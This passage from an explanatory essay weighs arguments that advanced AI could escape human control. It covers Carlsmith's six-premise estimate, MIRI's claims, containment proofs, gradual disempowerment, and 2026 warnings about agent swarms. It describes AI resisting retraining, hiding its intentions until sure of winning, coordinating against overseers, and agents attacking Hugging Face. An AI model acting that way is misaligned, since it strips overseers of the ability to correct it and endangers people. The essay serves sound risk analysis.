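2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and gain resources.
3. Training may instil goals that nobody intended.
4. A superintelligence could defeat people's attempts to correct it.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. For four steps to have a combined probability of 90%, each would need a probability of about 97%, given the steps before it. A much lower probability for any one step would greatly reduce the total.

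### Can a very intelligent system have a bad goal?

According to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (a goal that a system pursues for its own sake). Carlsmith's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of suicide chess, in which the players try to lose. A more intelligent program for this game would be better at losing, but it would not start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even if it learned what people mean by "good".

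The thesis is convincing, but it is only about what is possible. Carlsmith credits Chalmers with the point that intelligence and certain goals might tend to occur together in practice. For example, models that learn from human writing might pick up some human values along with human knowledge. MIRI compares the possible goals to lottery tickets, nearly all of them bad for humanity, but developers spend months training a model towards the goals they want rather than drawing them at random. The thesis means we can't assume that a superintelligence would be good just because it was intelligent, so a lot depends on how well training works.

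### Why would it seek power?

An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. People who want to open a restaurant and people who want to win an election both need money. MIRI argues that nearly any ambitious AI would also find it useful to stay switched on, gain resources and keep its present goals. If a system works to maximise a company's sales, retraining it to maximise customer satisfaction would probably reduce sales. The system could therefore resist retraining because of its current goal, without fearing death or hating people.

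MIRI adds that a system able to finish long, difficult projects has to be persistent and work around obstacles. Its example is Stockfish, a leading chess program, which always plays to win and changes its plans at once when an opponent blocks them. But Stockfish does nothing to stop people from closing it, because its calculations cover only the board. Persistence leads to power-seeking only in a system that also understands how real-world power would help it. Carlsmith calls this understanding "strategic awareness" and includes it in his definition of the systems that worry him.

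The goal also has to extend far enough into the future. A system whose goal covers only its current answer gains nothing from controlling a data centre next year. Amodei has raised a different objection, that the argument tacitly assumes AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In *On the adolescence of technology*, a forum discussion of his essay, one participant replies that this is a carefully argued conclusion, and that a complicated goal can still produce single-minded behaviour. That seems right, since having many goals doesn't make resources any less useful. To protect people, developers would have to reliably instil a particular kind of goal, such as a strong aversion to overriding them.

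### Would training produce the wrong goals?

Engineers train a modern model by adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well. They don't write goals into it, and different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem and thinks developers are a long way from being able to make a superintelligence pursue even a badly chosen goal.

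MIRI's main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people did not end up wanting descendants above all else. They wanted sweet and fatty food, which was once a good guide to nutrition, and kept wanting it after they invented junk food. MIRI expects AI to acquire similar stand-ins for its developers' goals, which would work well enough in training but fail once the system became capable enough to have new options.

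Carlsmith also finds the comparison sobering, but he points out that people will control much of how they build AI. Developers can test a model and retrain it, whereas natural selection had no way to check what people wanted. But most available tests examine behaviour, and MIRI compares them to judging a candidate for high office by letting him play a board game while he knows you are watching. In *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment from January 2024, Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and the model kept them secret during evaluation. The experiment shows that tests can miss a bad goal. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates one, because the researchers planted the instructions. Recent models also tend to suspect that they are being tested, which makes the tests even less reliable.

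A system may not need perfect goals to be safe. Carlsmith requires only that it not seek power in the situations it will encounter, which developers can influence by limiting its abilities and access. He thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. MIRI thinks such training would change a superintelligence's behaviour without changing its goals. Nobody can yet inspect a model's goals well enough to settle the disagreement.

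### Could people correct a system that resisted?

MIRI suggests thinking of a superintelligence as, at least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of research every week. MIRI expects such a system to beat humanity for the same reason a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

If just 1% of those two hundred years went to physical tests that nobody could speed up, the work would take about two years instead of a week. MIRI accepts that tests would slow the system down, but expects it to need few of them because a fast thinker would plan carefully, as designers of space probes do. MIRI also expects the system to prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which could run experiments much faster than human-scale equipment. Both replies are plausible, but MIRI doesn't estimate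 how much time either approach would save.

Greater intelligence does not automatically bring control. Some writers point out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on people, who are more intelligent. Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Still, he sees a big difference between a misaligned AI and an ordinary industrial accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI would actively work against the people trying to contain it. Oversight also generally becomes less reliable the further a system's abilities exceed those of its overseers. In a 2023 passage quoted by MIRI, OpenAI acknowledged that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are.

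Carlsmith puts more hope in early corrections. Weaker systems would probably steal money or seize infrastructure before any system could disempower humanity, and people might respond with recalls, new laws or international bans. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. Such corrections could fail if AI improved too fast for anyone to learn from the accidents, or if using safer methods made careful developers fall behind. MIRI adds that a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was sure to win, which is a good reason not to expect a warning from it. But weaker systems would come first and be worse at hiding their intentions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face have already given such a warning.

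### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, has strategic awareness and outdoes the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
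| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the tendency |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act first |
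| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | People may contain it |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | The AI might create a good future |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

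Changing one or two premises is enough to move the result a long way:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Premise 1 raised to 100% | 8% |
| Premises 1 and 2 both raised to 100% | 10% |
| Premise 3 raised to 80% | 10% |
| Premise 3 lowered to 10% | 1% |
| Premises 3 and 5 both raised to 80% | 21% |

The third row is close to the situation in late 2026. The best agents can plan and are arguably superhuman at some kinds of hacking, and companies clearly want to build more of them. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith about everything else in 2021 might now say 10% without having become more pessimistic about alignment. But a system that barely satisfied the first premise would be easier to stop than the ones he had in mind, so the later figures might need to be lower.

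A long chain of premises can make a risk look too small. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability. Someone who gives each of six premises 90% gets 53% overall. If they split each premise into two and give every part 90%, they get 28%. Carlsmith tried to guard against this with a three-premise version, which also came to about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

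A more basic criticism is that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his result as a lower bound for this type of catastrophe, but he would add only a percentage point or two for the missing scenarios.

A fault tree can include those scenarios explicitly. This is a diagram from safety engineering that starts with a disaster and works back through everything that could cause it. Some branches need several failures together, and others need only one of several. Luuk cites a 2016 fault-tree analysis of AI catastrophe by Barrett and Baum. To see why the extra branches matter, suppose that Carlsmith's route has a 5% chance and that four other routes have 3% each (invented figures). If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one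 leads to catastrophe is

1 − 0.95 × 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.16

or three times the chance of the main route alone. If the other routes would succeed only in worlds where the main one did too, the total would stay at 5%. A fault tree doesn't remove the guesswork, since somebody still has to estimate every branch and how far the branches overlap, but it does stop people from mistaking one route for the whole risk.

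Carlsmith has doubts in the other direction too. His scenario feels to him like one very specific way the future could go, and most such visions turn out wrong. He also discusses it mostly with people who already worry about it.

### Is control mathematically impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no engineering could guarantee control of a superintelligence. Their proof builds on the halting problem, Turing's result that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

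If someone had written a perfect checker, it would always report correctly, in a finite time, whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. Someone could then write a trick program that runs another program in isolation and does something harmful if that program ever stops. The trick program would be harmful exactly when the other program stops, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so a perfect checker can't exist.

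The proof is about programs in general, so it doesn't settle whether people could control one particular machine. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, but anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and then exits will stop. Even Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about control, concedes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reach a similar impossibility result for alignment, but they add that engineers could build provably aligned systems from operations already proved safe. They also want every such system to be guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps.

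Alfonseca and colleagues also set a very high standard for containment by requiring their controller to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A real controller could block any program it couldn't verify as harmless, though some useful work would be lost. Their theorem applies equally to ordinary software, and they note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of absolute safety.

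They reply that engineers can verify only restricted kinds of software, such as train-scheduling programs, while a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. This is a serious practical difficulty, and nobody can yet verify even today's large models. But the difficulty does not follow from the theorem, which would be true even if a superintelligence were easy to verify.

Yampolskiy has a more practical argument, which Koçak and colleagues extracted from his podcast interview. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more and people would get no second chance. If the chance of losing control were 1% every year, the chance of losing it at some point in a century would be 63%. But if the yearly risk started at 1% and halved each year as people learned, the total risk would never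 exceed 2%.

### Losing control without a fight

People could also lose control without any machine resisting them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over more and more of what people do until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They argue that the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want, because the incentives that shape them would no longer depend on people.

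Competition could drive people to give up control. Suppose an insurance company lets AI settle claims without human review and therefore grows 10% a year faster than its rival. After seven years it has nearly doubled in size relative to the rival, whose directors must either copy it or fall further behind. People could also lose influence over governments. A state that depends on taxes from workers has good reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If nearly all its revenue came from automated companies, it could ignore workers without losing much revenue.

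The economic law of comparative advantage shows that a person can gain by trading even with someone who is better at everything, and some people find this reassuring about superintelligence. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals, while a person can write one report or cook four meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the machine could write two reports, but the person could write only a quarter of one, so both can gain if the person cooks and trades meals for reports. MIRI objects that the law fails when the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker one. It gives the example of horses, which people stopped "trading" with once they had cars. Even if the machines are peaceful, the law implies only that people do better by trading than by not trading, and they might still earn too little to live on.

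Aligned AI might not prevent any of this, since every system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Chin and colleagues also define control to include the ability to change goals. By that standard, a society that could no longer choose new goals would have lost control, even if its machines kept achieving the ones it had set twenty years earlier.

The hardest thing to show is that the loss of control would be permanent. For a long time people could take decisions back from AI if they accepted the disadvantages, and the AI's owners might keep control even as everyone else lost it. A slow process also leaves time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. But there might never be an obvious moment to act, because each step would look like an ordinary business decision.

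### Intelligence without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that people are powerful because of their tools, not their raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" stops making sense once one distinguishes a system's capabilities from its power. They would control AI with methods that don't depend on its goals, including audits, automatic circuit breakers and "least privilege" (giving a system only the access it needs for its job).

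They also expect AI to spread slowly. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, they distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. Laws, habits and fear of expensive mistakes can delay diffusion for years.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project deny both that advanced AI would spread slowly and that control without alignment would be enough. Slow adoption offers some protection against disasters that can happen only if AI is already running hospitals and power grids. It offers less protection against a system inside an AI company, which doesn't need customers to copy itself or break into other computers. Slow adoption would also slow gradual disempowerment but not prevent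 it.

Luuk also separates intelligence from power. In his account, a superintelligence could cause a fast catastrophe only if it had the necessary knowledge or acquired it quickly, turned it into control over the world, and then misused that control. In his simulations, an agent that always chose the best available experiment finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were digital and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. People would therefore be best protected against a system that had to invent a new physical technology, because they would have much more time. They would not have that extra time in a fully digital attack or in what Luuk calls a "disaster waiting to happen", in which a catastrophic weapon already exists and only a narrow authorisation step protects it. Limiting the AI to the access it needs, known as least privilege, would help in both cases, provided that the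 AI could not break in or persuade somebody to give it more access.

### Help from other AI systems

Many people who accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous expect AI to help make it safe. People would align a system slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align the next, and so on, so that each overseer would be only slightly less capable than the system it aligned. MIRI rejects this plan because it expects the early systems to be unaligned and considers alignment research too complex to entrust to them. Small errors could also add up. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the right goals, the goals would survive ten handovers about 90% of the time, but this would fall to about 60% if each handover had a 95% chance.

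The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's automated researchers did well against faults they could measure, but models are still poor at judging which safety research is worth doing. That is a handicap if the most important faults are hard to measure. The blog Bayesian Investor agrees with MIRI that AI can surpass human level but thinks MIRI is too pessimistic about alignment. A commenter on MIRI's statement thinks that three years of work with nearly human-level AI before superintelligence arrived would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. That would lower MIRI's 90% estimate of a takeover to about 30%.

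Others expect rival AI systems to keep one another in check. According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun argues that an AI trying to manipulate someone would first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as intelligent and work like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. This would make it hard for a single system to take over while the others remained loyal.

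Having AI assistants police one another would help much less if they shared a fault or worked together. Carlsmith points out that copies of a system may coordinate better than groups of people do, and that even AIs with different goals might join forces against people. The Hugging Face agents cooperated although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they are weak evidence about how competing companies' systems would behave, because they came from one company and were working on the same test. LeCun's argument also doesn't address passive loss of control, since people who rely on AIs to police one another have already delegated a good deal to them.

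### The warnings of September 2026

This argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

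Senior researchers supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10% in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers with more seniority were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expected that, without more robust alignment, people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence, and that most people could then die.

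Others dismissed the warning. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it a "doom loop" and said the free market and cooperation between industry and government could reduce the harm. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed everyone. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to postpone its stock market listing until somebody investigated Coxon's claims.

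Some critics suspected that Anthropic was using fear as marketing before a listing that could value it at $2 trillion. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, because he left two months before he would have received his shares. Still, the researchers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who believe that AI could end the world are more likely to work on its safety, and they discuss the question mostly with one another. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% risk of extinction "not unreasonable" but also said that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess. The article adds that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing a loss of control. That finding is compatible with Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings, which concern systems that don't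 exist yet.

On 12 September Amodei warned more specifically that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He called on the industry to slow down. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* that Anthropic committed only to the first part of his plan, giving outside evaluators permanent access to its systems on the same terms as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised the same access. Elon Musk also backed a slowdown, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026).

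Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security specialists were divided. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought that swarms of AI agents could already do billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought it would be nearly impossible to take over the whole internet because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched".

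Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed to a practical limit on swarms of AI agents, which need a model and a lot of computing power. An ordinary botnet, by contrast, costs almost nothing to run once it has hijacked its machines. The supplier of a commercial model can cut a swarm off, and if the swarm uses an open model, somebody has to pay for the computing. A swarm might steal computing power, but most hijacked home devices are far too weak to run a leading model, so it would have to break into data centres and stay there unnoticed.

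Amodei's prediction covers March to September 2027, so people will soon be able to check it. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would be more than a hundred times the threshold that Stix and colleagues set for bounded loss of control, but less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Even if damage reached a trillion dollars, Carlsmith thought humanity would more likely than not avoid permanent disempowerment.
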